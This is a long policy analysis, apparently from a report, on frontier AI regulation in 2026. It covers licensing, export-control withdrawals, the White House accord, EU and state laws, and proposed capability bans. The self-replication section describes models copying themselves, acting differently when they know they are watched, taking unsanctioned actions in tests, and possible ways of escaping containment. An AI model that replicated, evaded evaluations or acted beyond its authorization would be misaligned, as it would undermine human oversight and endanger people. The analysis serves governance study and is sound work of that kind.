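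News reports such as the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) described those 30 days as coming before wider release. The law firm Taft's summary, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, puts them earlier, before the model goes even to selected "trusted partners", whom the government helps select. Taft also quotes a clause that bars reading the order as authorizing a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting" requirement.

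Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export controls, which govern what Americans may supply to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models, Claude Mythos 5 and its public version, Claude Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, called the episode a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Americans lost access too, presumably because Anthropic had no quick way to tell them from foreign users. The models came back on July 1, after nineteen days.

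On June 26 OpenAI confirmed that it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited group of government-vetted organizations. It did so under pressure from the administration, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). OpenAI added that it did not want such a process to become the long-term default.

An article in Just Security, an online journal on law and security, had argued that the president could not lawfully impose a licensing requirement without a statute, and that courts would immediately block any attempt. Export control law provided a statute, though Congress wrote it to govern exports, not what Americans may use at home.

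Commentators who agree on little else describe the result as a de facto licensing or preapproval system. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, wrote that GPT-5.6 had settled whether Anthropic was a special case. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) says the voluntary programme was an involuntary preapproval system from the start. The left-leaning Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that the administration finished the framework in early August and did not publish it. Someone who read only the June order would conclude that the United States does not license AI, much as someone who read only European statutes in 2000 would have missed the moratorium on GM crops.

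This system has only one part of a licence, an authority able to refuse. Companies cannot see the threshold, and no public rule explains how to appeal. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls it the worst version of licensing, arbitrary and after the fact. It suggests that the administration acted less out of fear of the model than out of anger at Anthropic, which had insisted on safeguards for military uses of Claude. That motive is a guess, but secret criteria make it hard to rule out. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argues more generally that a government able to block a company's revenue can extract concessions. It draws a comparison with China, where the authorities decide which AI products citizens may use and what those products may tell them.

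The events of June 2026 are therefore strong evidence that the American government can stop a release within days. But we can't infer much from them about what a published licensing law would do, because the restraint lasted under three weeks in the best-documented case and nobody outside the government knows what would have triggered it again.

### The White House accord

The next arrangement was public and much weaker. On September 29, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the accord's contents as voluntary commitments, and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists internal controls, audits and board oversight among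 them.

The accord had no deadlines until the administration's AI task force met the companies on December 3. By December 31, each company must now form an internal team and hire an outside auditor, both to monitor the safety of its models. Deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that a company faces no penalty for missing a deadline.

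An auditor whom a company chooses and pays can find problems with a model but cannot keep it off the market. The effect of such audits depends largely on whether the auditors publish anything. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms for the companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

### European and state laws

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", and presumes that models above the 10²⁵ threshold belong in this category. Developers have two weeks to notify the European Commission that a model has reached the threshold or will reach it. They must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce the serious risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and guard the model against theft. Companies can follow an official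 code of practice to show that they comply. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices fit the code and California's law.

Developers do not need the European Commission's approval to release a model. But since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall one, and to fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. PPC Land reports that the Commission negotiated access to Anthropic's Mythos model before it had those powers.

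California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and places the most requirements on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a safety framework, report on each new model at release, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within fifteen days. They must also send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in models they use only internally. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects how California carries out the law to influence policy in other states and abroad.

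New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois has passed a third law of this type, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that all three rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

Legislators in two of these states wanted a stronger rule. California's SB 1047 would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. New York's RAISE Act contained a similar prohibition when the legislature passed it in June 2025, but legislators agreed to drop the prohibition as part of the deal under which Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act.

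| Rule | Whom it covers | What it requires | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, June 2026 | Models above a secret cyber threshold | Nothing, since early access is voluntary | Not by itself |
| US export controls | Models that the Commerce Department restricts | Government permission to serve foreigners | Yes, as in June 2026 |
| White House accord | The six companies that signed | Safety teams, outside auditors, board oversight | No |
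| EU AI Act | Models above 10²⁵ operations and others the Commission designates | Tests, risk reduction, incident reports | Only afterwards, by demanding withdrawal |
| California's SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, mainly large ones | Published framework and reports | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Mainly large frontier developers | Published framework and reports | No |

The only American rule that has stopped a release is one that nobody designed for the purpose.

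### What companies and legislators propose

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on the day Trump signed his order, would make testing compulsory but leave the decision to release a model to its developer. Once the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had the staff and equipment, the most capable models would need its evaluation before public release. CAISI would recommend safeguards but could not approve or block releases, and the developer would publish the findings along with its response.

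OpenAI's plan would also have Congress give CAISI a deadline. If CAISI missed it for lack of people or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. Under an ordinary licence, a product stays off the market until the authority approves it, as seed companies found in Europe. Under OpenAI's plan, Congress could weaken the rule just by cutting CAISI's budget.

Other parts of OpenAI's plan are firmer. An independent auditor would check large developers every year, and outside assessors certified by CAISI would periodically examine their most capable internal systems and their progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development. Federal agencies would not use frontier systems without a recognized evaluation, so developers would need one to sell these systems to the government, even though the evaluation carries no veto.

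Amodei has moved the other way since his June design, which dealt with deployment. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. By November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, was outlining legislation that would also regulate work inside the companies. As Stanton (2026) describes it in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, a company would assess the risks each time it began training a frontier model or put one to work internally. Government agencies or testers they license would examine the models, and the government could block training and internal use as well as release. Outside evaluators would work in each company with "roughly employee-like access".

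Under the plan, a model much stronger than its predecessors also could not help build the next generation until a waiting period had passed, perhaps 60 to 90 days (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). A fixed wait gets stricter as development speeds up. If a company finishes a new model every six months, a 90-day wait leaves the model about three months to work on its successor. If the interval shrinks to three months, the successor is finished by the time the wait ends. Anthropic already waits 14 days voluntarily, and it postponed training its next model from November to January.

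Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, and his position is far less restrictive than that of people who want to prohibit superintelligence. On the day his November essay appeared, Altman and Greg Brockman, another OpenAI founder, published a memo that went beyond their company's June plan. They proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, with companies proving their safeguards before crossing each threshold. This would amount to licensing in stages if someone other than the companies judged the proof.

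Three U.S. senators have been negotiating a bill that would give developers a duty to design their products to prevent catastrophes. It would also let the government block the release of certain advanced models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge those decisions in federal court, according to a Reuters report summarized in Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). The senators had published no text by mid-September and still disagreed about who should test the models. A House draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes another House bill that could become the first comprehensive federal framework. Democrats take control of both chambers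 in January 2027, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia, told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass.

Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, think most of these plans regulate the wrong thing. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, they argue for regulating companies based on characteristics such as high annual spending on AI research. Computing thresholds go out of date, and many dangers come from a developer's conduct as a whole, such as how it protects its secrets and what it does with models it never releases. Testing one finished model reveals little about either. A spending threshold would also exempt universities and start-ups.

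Their approach of supervising companies handles hidden conduct better than a release test does. But it doesn't by itself require anyone to approve a particular model, and it would miss a small company that built something dangerous cheaply. Legislators could combine the two approaches, as the aviation regulator that Amodei takes as his model does by certifying both aircraft designs and the airlines that fly them.

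### Capture, substitution and the certificate effect

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, dismissed Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they bind. He argued that large laboratories can absorb fixed costs but the many businesses with small custom models cannot. He is right that fixed costs weigh more heavily on small companies. If testing and paperwork cost $20 million for each model, that would be 0.1 percent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion and 40 percent for one that takes in $50 million. Approval costs of a similar size helped confine GM seed in America to a few big crops and a few big firms.

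The usual reply is to set a threshold that exempts small companies. At California's $500 million line, the same cost would be 4 percent of revenue, which is a burden but hardly prohibitive. However, VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models that anyone can download and strip of their guardrails. It will be hard to write a law that spares small developers and still covers all dangerous models.

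A company that only wanted protection from competitors would have little reason to propose that officials be able to halt its own training runs. But a speed limit on all frontier companies also keeps the leaders in front, and Amodei pairs his proposed limit with export controls and other measures to hold back Chinese laboratories. He has acknowledged that his calls for regulation have led to accusations of regulatory capture. Whether those accusations are fair matters less than whether the law would restrain the leaders, which it can do even if they lobbied for it.

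A second worry is that companies offer tests to avoid something stricter. The accord gives this some support. The six companies signed it seventeen days after Amodei's September essay, and the task force that now runs it has the job of preventing overregulation, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). By early December, VandeHei and Allen could find no new laws and no real enforcement. But the Republican Congress had shown little interest in AI laws even before the accord.

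Preemption, the power of a federal law to override state ones, is the more concrete danger. OpenAI's June plan would replace state laws on frontier safety with a single national framework. States could then no longer give themselves the power to block releases, and CAISI would not have that power either. Khan (2026) goes through the plan provision by provision in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* and notes that it came out the week Altman was meeting congressional leaders. The Obernolte–Trahan draft partly addresses the danger by limiting preemption to three years, after which states could act again if the federal rules proved weak.

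The companies' record on this is mixed. Anthropic supported transparency laws in 2025, arguing that disclosure would show legislators what to regulate, and asked for binding tests once the risks looked clearer. In that case the weak rule was a first step. Altman favoured a licence in 2023 and an evaluation with no veto in June 2026, then moved back towards hard limits five months later. Legislators would be unwise to base a law on company positions that can change this quickly.

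Finally, customers and courts may read approval as a certificate of safety. Airlines and passengers relied on the Federal Aviation Administration's 2017 certification of the Boeing 737 MAX, but the agency had left much of the safety assessment to Boeing. Two crashes killed 346 people before it grounded the aircraft in March 2019. An AI licence would also cover only some of the risks. A model that passed all four of Amodei's tests might still be good at fraud, and a buyer could easily assume the licence covered that too.

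Publishing the results and keeping developers liable would both help. OpenAI's plan does both, and gives companies that comply no blanket protection from lawsuits. The certificate effect may also be smaller for AI than it was for fingerprint payments, which Illinois legislators hoped to make respectable. Hundreds of millions of people started using chatbots without waiting for anyone's approval, so there are fewer hesitant users for a licence to reassure. Hospitals, banks and government departments are more hesitant, and they are the customers most likely to ask for a certificate.

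### Which earlier record fits

The record of wiretapping law is a poor guide to AI licensing, though people turn to it first. American judges handle thousands of wiretap applications in a busy year and approve nearly all of them, and the restraint comes from requests that prosecutors never file. A frontier AI regulator might see a few dozen models a year from half a dozen companies. An approval rate would mean little with so few applications, and each refusal would be a political event with billions of dollars at stake. The regulator would know every applicant well, which would help it judge their honesty but also make it easier for them to win it over.

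GM crops are a closer comparison. A handful of large companies apply, the authority can refuse or fail to decide, and the product is visible once it is on sale. Anyone can question a public AI model, much as a laboratory can test a crop. Europe's record suggests that a release licence backed by real power would restrain releases, and that companies would stop submitting models they expected the regulator to refuse.

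But a seed company has little use for a maize variety it cannot sell, whereas an AI developer can immediately use an unreleased model for its own research. Amodei's speed limit is meant to cover this use. Many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe that their strongest internal models can no longer be safely released, according to reporting that VandeHei and Allen cite. A licence that covered only release would not restrict the internal use of those models. Internal use resembles police face recognition more than farming, because it leaves no trace that outsiders can see. Police in San Francisco and New Orleans evaded both a ban and a permission law for years until somebody obtained their documents.

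Data centres are hard to hide, but from outside, a training run looks much like any other computing. Embedded evaluators are therefore the most important part of Amodei's plan for internal models, ahead of the power to block, because the government can't block a model it doesn't know about. California's summaries of internal risk are a weaker form of oversight because the company writes them.

The June withdrawals proved that the United States has a decision-maker who can say no, but it lacks one with published criteria and court oversight. The Senate draft would add the court oversight. Amodei asks for a defined administrative process and protection against political favouritism. The crop record gives a reason to add a deadline, since European officials could leave an application unanswered for more than a decade without having to defend a refusal. The deadline would need a different default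 from OpenAI's. For example, a regulator that missed it could have to explain the delay to a judge while the model stayed unreleased.

Outsiders have the least power to enforce these rules. Lawsuits by misidentified men in Detroit and fingerprinted workers in Illinois changed conduct that written rules had not, but neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act lets members of the public sue a developer for breaking it. The Senate's duty of care might, depending on who may enforce it. Even then, lawsuits work best for harms with an identifiable victim, and the harms a frontier licence is meant to prevent, such as an engineered epidemic, could be too large for any company to pay for. People inside the companies are therefore the most likely to give a warning. SB 53 protects some of them from retaliation, but the RAISE Act has no such protection of its own. An embedded evaluator would have less to lose than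 an employee by speaking up.

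## Prohibitions on specific AI capabilities

A licence lets a company go ahead if it passes the tests. Many scientists, campaigners and former politicians think some AI systems are too dangerous to license, and want governments to set "red lines" that nobody may cross. Some red lines are use prohibitions, such as a rule against letting software decide to launch a nuclear weapon. Others are capability prohibitions, such as a rule against any system able to copy itself onto new computers. The broadest is a prohibition on building superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at nearly everything.

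Supporters often compare red lines with arms control. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines all rest on the claim that some risks are intolerable, so governments should prohibit them rather than just manage them.

### Uses that governments already prohibit

The main binding list of prohibited uses is Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2, 2025. Besides limiting live face recognition by police, the Act as passed in 2024 prohibits seven practices. Nobody may sell or use AI that covertly manipulates people, or that exploits their age, disability or poverty, in ways likely to cause significant harm. The Act also forbids social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment, and predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile of their personality. Companies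 may not infer religion or sexual orientation from biometric data, and may not read emotions at work or in schools except for medical or safety reasons. They may not build face recognition databases by indiscriminately copying online pictures, as Clearview AI did. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. This is more than double the maximum for frontier developers.

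An inspector can apply the rule on emotion-recognition software without knowing how the software works. A supermarket that uses it on its cashiers breaks the law, while using it on customers falls under other rules. The rule's weakness is that the inspector cannot act until somebody installs the software.

Most governments that have written AI prohibitions have restricted how people use AI rather than what it can do. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, examined the EU and nineteen other places that have no frontier developer of their own. Prohibitions on use outnumbered prohibitions on capabilities by nearly four to one, and they conclude that enforcement therefore has to wait for harm. Only 22 percent of all the provisions they collected were in binding law. Part of the reason is that these governments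 have to deal with models built elsewhere, by companies they can neither license nor tax.

The case for prohibiting an AI capability is clearest for generating sexual images of children. Schwab and colleagues point out that a developer's choices of training data and safety tuning determine whether a model can produce these images, which can then appear wherever people use the model. Hardly anyone would argue that the images have a legitimate use, and few other dangerous abilities are so easy to separate from useful ones. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* reports that participants at an expert meeting in December 2025 proposed that no publicly available model should be able to make such images.

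International limits on AI also concern its uses. In 2021 all 193 members of UNESCO adopted a recommendation against social scoring and mass surveillance by AI, and in 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. Neither agreement requires developers to build anything differently or provides for inspections.

### What campaigners propose

The Global Call for AI Red Lines opened at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. Its signatories, now more than 300 public figures and 90 organizations, asked governments for an international agreement on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The campaign's website, *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, lists examples covering both uses and capabilities, from autonomous weapons without meaningful human control to systems that nobody can immediately shut down, but the organizers leave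 the choice and wording of the lines to negotiators. That probably helped them recruit signatories, because someone who mainly fears autonomous weapons and someone who wants to stop superintelligence could sign the same text without agreeing to the other's prohibition.

The organizers' plan was more modest than the call. By the end of 2026 they hoped for a UN resolution inviting negotiations, or a statement by willing governments launching them. They held six workshops in five countries, where the same six worries came up repeatedly: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and harm to children. A year after the launch they made recursive self-improvement a priority. CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) asks governments to limit it until companies can do it safely, and to replace the limits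 that companies set and judge for themselves with a common threshold that outsiders verify.

Governments have moved more towards testing than prohibition. In September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory tests of frontier AI and perhaps an international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). On November 24, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still asking countries to agree on common baselines and ways of verifying risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). The campaign will almost certainly miss its deadline.

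In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, published a one-sentence call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that developers would build it safely and controllably, and strong public support. The statement described superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*. People on both sides call the proposal a ban, but it is a moratorium because it includes conditions for lifting it. The statement does not identify who would certify the consensus or measure public support. If scientists never agreed, the moratorium would become a ban in practice, like the one on germ line gene therapy.

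The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute presented at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would prohibit training any new model with more than 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's. Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. People could keep using existing models.

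Inspectors would check these limits by tracking chips. The coalition would find existing AI chips through supply records, electricity use, intelligence and whistleblowers, and track new ones from the factory. Anyone who owned more than the equivalent of 16 H100s would have to keep them in monitored facilities. The H100 is a leading Nvidia chip from 2022, and sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025. States that broke the agreement would face diplomatic pressure, then sanctions, then possibly direct disruption of their projects. The halt might last decades. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it once researchers have a years-long record of solving problems in controlling AI, and there is strong protection against misuse and a single development project under global monitoring. They acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

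ControlAI, a campaign group, also wants a worldwide prohibition with mutual verification. Leahy and Alfour, in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, propose agreements that take effect only once enough countries have joined, so that none has to go first. They oppose an American ban on new data centres. They think it would push companies to move abroad or improve their algorithms, and would weaken the United States without stopping superintelligence. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, argues in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* that Britain should prohibit superintelligence at home and then bring other states together. He notes that Britain's AI Security Institute tests only the models that companies volunteer. A British ban would matter more than one in most countries because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but Google could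 move the work.

| Proposal | What it would forbid | How anyone would check | When it would end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Call, 2025 | For negotiators to decide | Perhaps an international verification body | Not stated |
| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Developing superintelligence | Not stated | Scientific consensus and strong public support |
| Scher and colleagues | Training above 10²⁴ operations; research towards superintelligence | Chip tracking, inspections, interviews | When safety conditions hold, possibly after decades |
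| Leahy and Alfour | Developing superintelligence anywhere | Mutual monitoring by states | Not stated |
| Browne | Developing superintelligence, first in Britain | Not stated | Not stated |

### Defining and finding a forbidden ability

A prohibition on a capability needs makers to know in advance whether their product will have it. The American rule on radio scanners meets this condition. An engineer decides which frequencies a scanner receives, so the maker knows before building it whether it is legal. AI developers choose the data and the computing power and then find out what the model can do. A law against building an AI system with a particular ability would therefore forbid an act that developers can recognize only afterwards.

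Legislators could instead prohibit releasing such a system, but the company might keep using it internally. They could require a developer that discovers the ability to stop and delete the model, but this relies on the developer looking for it. Or they could prohibit models that show early warning signs, which would also forbid some harmless models.

Companies have also set their own limits. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen developers promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated". In its framework, for example, OpenAI promises to halt development of a model with critical abilities in cyberattack until the company has specified safeguards that meet its standard. Such limits are conditional permissions that each company grants itself, since it may exceed them once it decides its safeguards are ready.

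The thresholds are also vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that Anthropic had quantified only one of its capability thresholds, for how much AI speeds up AI progress, and had not explained how to measure it. Anthropic's threshold for weapons of mass destruction depended on whether a model could "significantly help" people with basic technical training. A regulator could test this by comparing how well people perform with and without the model, but only on harmless substitute tasks, and someone would still have to decide how much help is significant.

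Greater precision also has drawbacks. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), researchers disagreed about whether red lines would work, and even supporters saw problems. One said that the more concrete a line is, the more "decoupled" it gets from the danger behind it. A broad definition of "self-improvement" could include a compiler, ordinary software that can make programs run faster. But a former researcher at a leading laboratory called a red line "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". That is a fair case for crude rules, which leave a company under pressure less to argue about.

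### Computing power as a substitute

Scher and colleagues propose limiting computing power, which avoids testing models for abilities. They cite an estimate that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, so their limit goes out of date just as a licence threshold does.

Suppose a dangerous ability needs 10²⁶ operations today, a hundred times the proposed limit. If the computing power needed falls threefold each year, a legal run could produce that ability in a little over four years. After five years, the limit would have to be 243 times lower, at about 4 × 10²¹ operations, to forbid everything it forbids today. That is below the level at which the agreement would monitor anyone. The chip rule would weaken too, because after two and a half years one chip would do the work that sixteen do today. Progress can also come in jumps. The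 transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed by an estimated factor of 7.2 on its own.

The proposal therefore also restricts research. Governments would ban work on more capable general AI, and inspectors would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and check that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this work, so monitoring them is conceivable. They acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea and that a government could abuse a system for tracking scientists, but they argue that a race to superintelligence would concentrate power far more.

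The limits on chips and on training don't quite match either. Sixteen H100s running at half speed would take about two years to reach the upper training limit of 10²⁴ operations, but they would pass the lower limit in about a week. Anyone with that many chips could skip the approval that medium-sized runs require, and inspectors might never know.

### Self-replication, from wording to enforcement

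One of the campaign's examples would prohibit AI systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". Before the campaign, Chinese and Western scientists had called in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) for limits on systems that copy themselves without oversight. The fear is that such a system could spread across the internet faster than people could shut it down.

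A ban on AI systems that can copy themselves covers too much if read literally, because a model is a file and any AI agent that can use a computer can copy a file. The danger is that a model could obtain its own file, get a computer with stolen or earned money, start a working copy there and keep it running when people try to stop it. A drafter might therefore forbid systems that can start a copy on a machine outside their developer's control and keep it running for a week without human help. The one-week threshold is arbitrary, but a court could apply it.

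Whether an AI model can replicate itself depends on how replication is defined. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that AI had crossed the red line on self-replication. They reported that two freely downloadable models, given access to their own files and a machine to run on, had copied themselves, one in five of ten attempts and the other in nine. In April 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute published tests of the whole replication process. The best model it tested passed at least half the time in 15 of 20 groups of tasks, but struggled with identity checks at cloud companies and with making copies that lasted. The institute concluded that no model it tested was a credible threat. Models have since become much better at long computer tasks.

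A ban on unauthorized self-copying is also hard to test, because a tester who tells a model to copy itself has authorized it. If copying on instruction still counts as a violation, most capable agents will eventually fail the test. If only unprompted copying counts, it will be rare and easy to miss. A model that copies itself in one attempt out of a hundred has a 37 percent chance of getting through a hundred attempts without doing so. Testers need 299 clean attempts to be 95 percent sure that the rate is below one in a hundred, and even a lower rate could produce many copies of a popular model, which may run millions of times a day.

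More attempts don't help if the model recognizes the test. Participants in The Future Society's meeting said that advanced systems had already acted differently when they knew people were watching. Realistic tests can also be dangerous. Schwab and colleagues recount that in July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported nineteen cases, in ten test runs, of agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems or people. Testers could confine the agent more tightly, but that would give it more reason to conclude that the situation is artificial.

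Models also gain abilities after release, when users connect them to better tools or train them further. The scanner law dealt with a similar problem by covering radios that a user could readily alter. An AI rule could require testers to try the obvious alterations, though they will miss others.

If a model fails a test for a prohibited ability, a regulator can order the developer to stop using it, lock up the file and retrain it. If strangers have already downloaded the model, that order comes too late, as would revoking a licence. Participants in the December 2025 meeting therefore also wanted rules about a model's surroundings. Developers would deny it direct access to the hardware it runs on and to large financial or cloud services, and cloud companies would log large workloads. An inspector can check whether a cloud company verifies its customers far more easily than whether a model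 is capable of deception. The participants doubted that these rules would contain a very capable system, which might find a back door or persuade a person to help. For less capable models, rules on surroundings look more enforceable than a prohibition on the ability itself.

### Ball and Tegmark

Dean Ball, the policy analyst who prefers regulating companies to regulating models, debated the superintelligence statement in late 2025 with Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and co-founder of the institute that published the statement. Shapira moderated the debate and published it as *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*.

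Ball's main objection was that a law banning superintelligence would have to define it, and any definition would catch systems that people want. He imagined an AI that had solved the great open problems of mathematics, advanced several sciences, and become better than anyone at legal reasoning and coding. He expected one by about 2030 and did not think it would be inherently dangerous. He said that in practice lawmakers would prohibit whichever model came two generations after the current one.

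Tegmark replied that the law didn't need to mention superintelligence. Companies would have to show independent experts that a powerful system would not, for example, escape control or teach terrorists to make biological weapons, much as drug makers have to show the Food and Drug Administration that a medicine's benefits outweigh its harms. A company that couldn't show this would have to come back when it could. Ball pointed out that this was a licensing regime, and Tegmark agreed that he had modelled it on the rules for other technologies.

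So under questioning the prohibition became a strict permission law. Both bar anyone from building until someone is satisfied, but they differ in who that is. Under the statement, the scientific community and the public must be satisfied, and their decision covers everyone at once. Under Tegmark's version, an agency decides on one applicant at a time, and like any other agency it could be captured or underfunded.

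Ball doubted that companies could supply the proof. Aviation regulators ask a manufacturer for specific facts, such as whether a turbine blade meets a technical standard, not for proof that a plane will never crash. Nobody has comparable standards for a system that can do almost anything. Tegmark replied that regulators can set the acceptable risk and let companies work out how to meet it, as they do when a nuclear operator must show that a meltdown is less likely than once in 10,000 years. But engineers estimate that figure from the known failure rates of parts, and no one has such rates for a superintelligent system, so Ball's argument is stronger on this point.

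Ball also predicted mission creep. He expected that an agency with power over general AI would soon face demands to stop models that cost people their jobs, and that established industries would use it against competitors. He preferred to let standards develop through experience and lawsuits, and to guard physical bottlenecks, for instance by requiring DNA synthesis companies to screen their orders. Tegmark thought that learning from mistakes had worked for cars, but that some technologies, such as hydrogen bombs, are too powerful for that approach. When Ball said that a developer would be liable for the damage, Tegmark asked whom it would pay if everyone was extinct. Ball conceded that liability handles extreme risks badly, though he found the evidence for extinction unpersuasive.

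Much of the disagreement is about how likely disaster is. Ball put it at 0.01 percent, a figure he later said he had made up on the spot because he did not take the concept seriously. Someone who believes that number will see mostly drawbacks in a prohibition, however well written it is.

Ball's remaining objection concerns how a prohibition would end. He argues that researchers can't establish that superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of it, so some group would need permission, and that group would hold a dangerous monopoly. Scher and colleagues accept a single monitored project as a possible ending. Tegmark wanted companies to build controllable tools in the meantime, such as AI for drug discovery and self-driving cars. People would then give up less by waiting, but this doesn't explain how anyone would gather the evidence of safety. Nathan Labenz, who signed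 the statement and hosts The Cognitive Revolution, conceded that turning the statement into effective policy would not be easy and that a country acting alone would run real competitive risks.

### What earlier prohibitions suggest

Justice Department lawyers got around the 1934 wiretap ban by reading one verb narrowly. A rule that bans AI self-replication without "explicit human authorization" could also be evaded through interpretation, because a company could treat one line in an employee's instructions as permission for every copy an agent later made. Participants in The Future Society's meeting expected governments and companies to cite national security and claim that superficial oversight was enough.

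Police in San Francisco avoided the city's ban on facial recognition by asking other forces to run searches for them. An AI developer could likewise avoid a national ban by training a model in another country or through a partner, which is why most campaigners for AI bans want a worldwide rule. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

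When California's moratorium on face recognition in body cameras lapsed with nothing to replace it, police were roughly back where they had started. If a four-year limit on AI training lapsed the same way, developers would be well ahead of where they had started. If research had continued at its usual pace, they could do with the same chips what had taken 81 times as many before the limit. Several years of progress would arrive at once, with no rule in place.

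Weapons treaties are a more encouraging precedent. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention have overseen the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme for years after joining it. But the chemical treaty defines a weapon largely by purpose, so a waterworks may keep chlorine that an army may not put in shells. That makes it closer to a ban on certain uses, backed by very good inspection, than to a ban on a substance. Inspectors can also check whether a factory holds more of a chemical than its business needs, but there is no comparable quantity to check for a dangerous AI model.

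AI also differs in how much harm a single violation could do. A ban on police face recognition that stops 85 percent of searches achieves most of its purpose. If one uncontrolled system could cause irreversible harm, the few violations matter more than the many that the law prevents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that twenty developers would each build a system with a 5 percent chance of catastrophe, making the chance of at least one catastrophe 64 percent. A prohibition that nineteen of them obey lowers that chance to 5 percent. A licence that approves ten systems, after tests that reduce the risk of each to 0.5 percent, also lowers it to about 5 percent if nobody evades the licence. The choice between them depends on whether the tests reduce the risk tenfold, which nobody can yet demonstrate.

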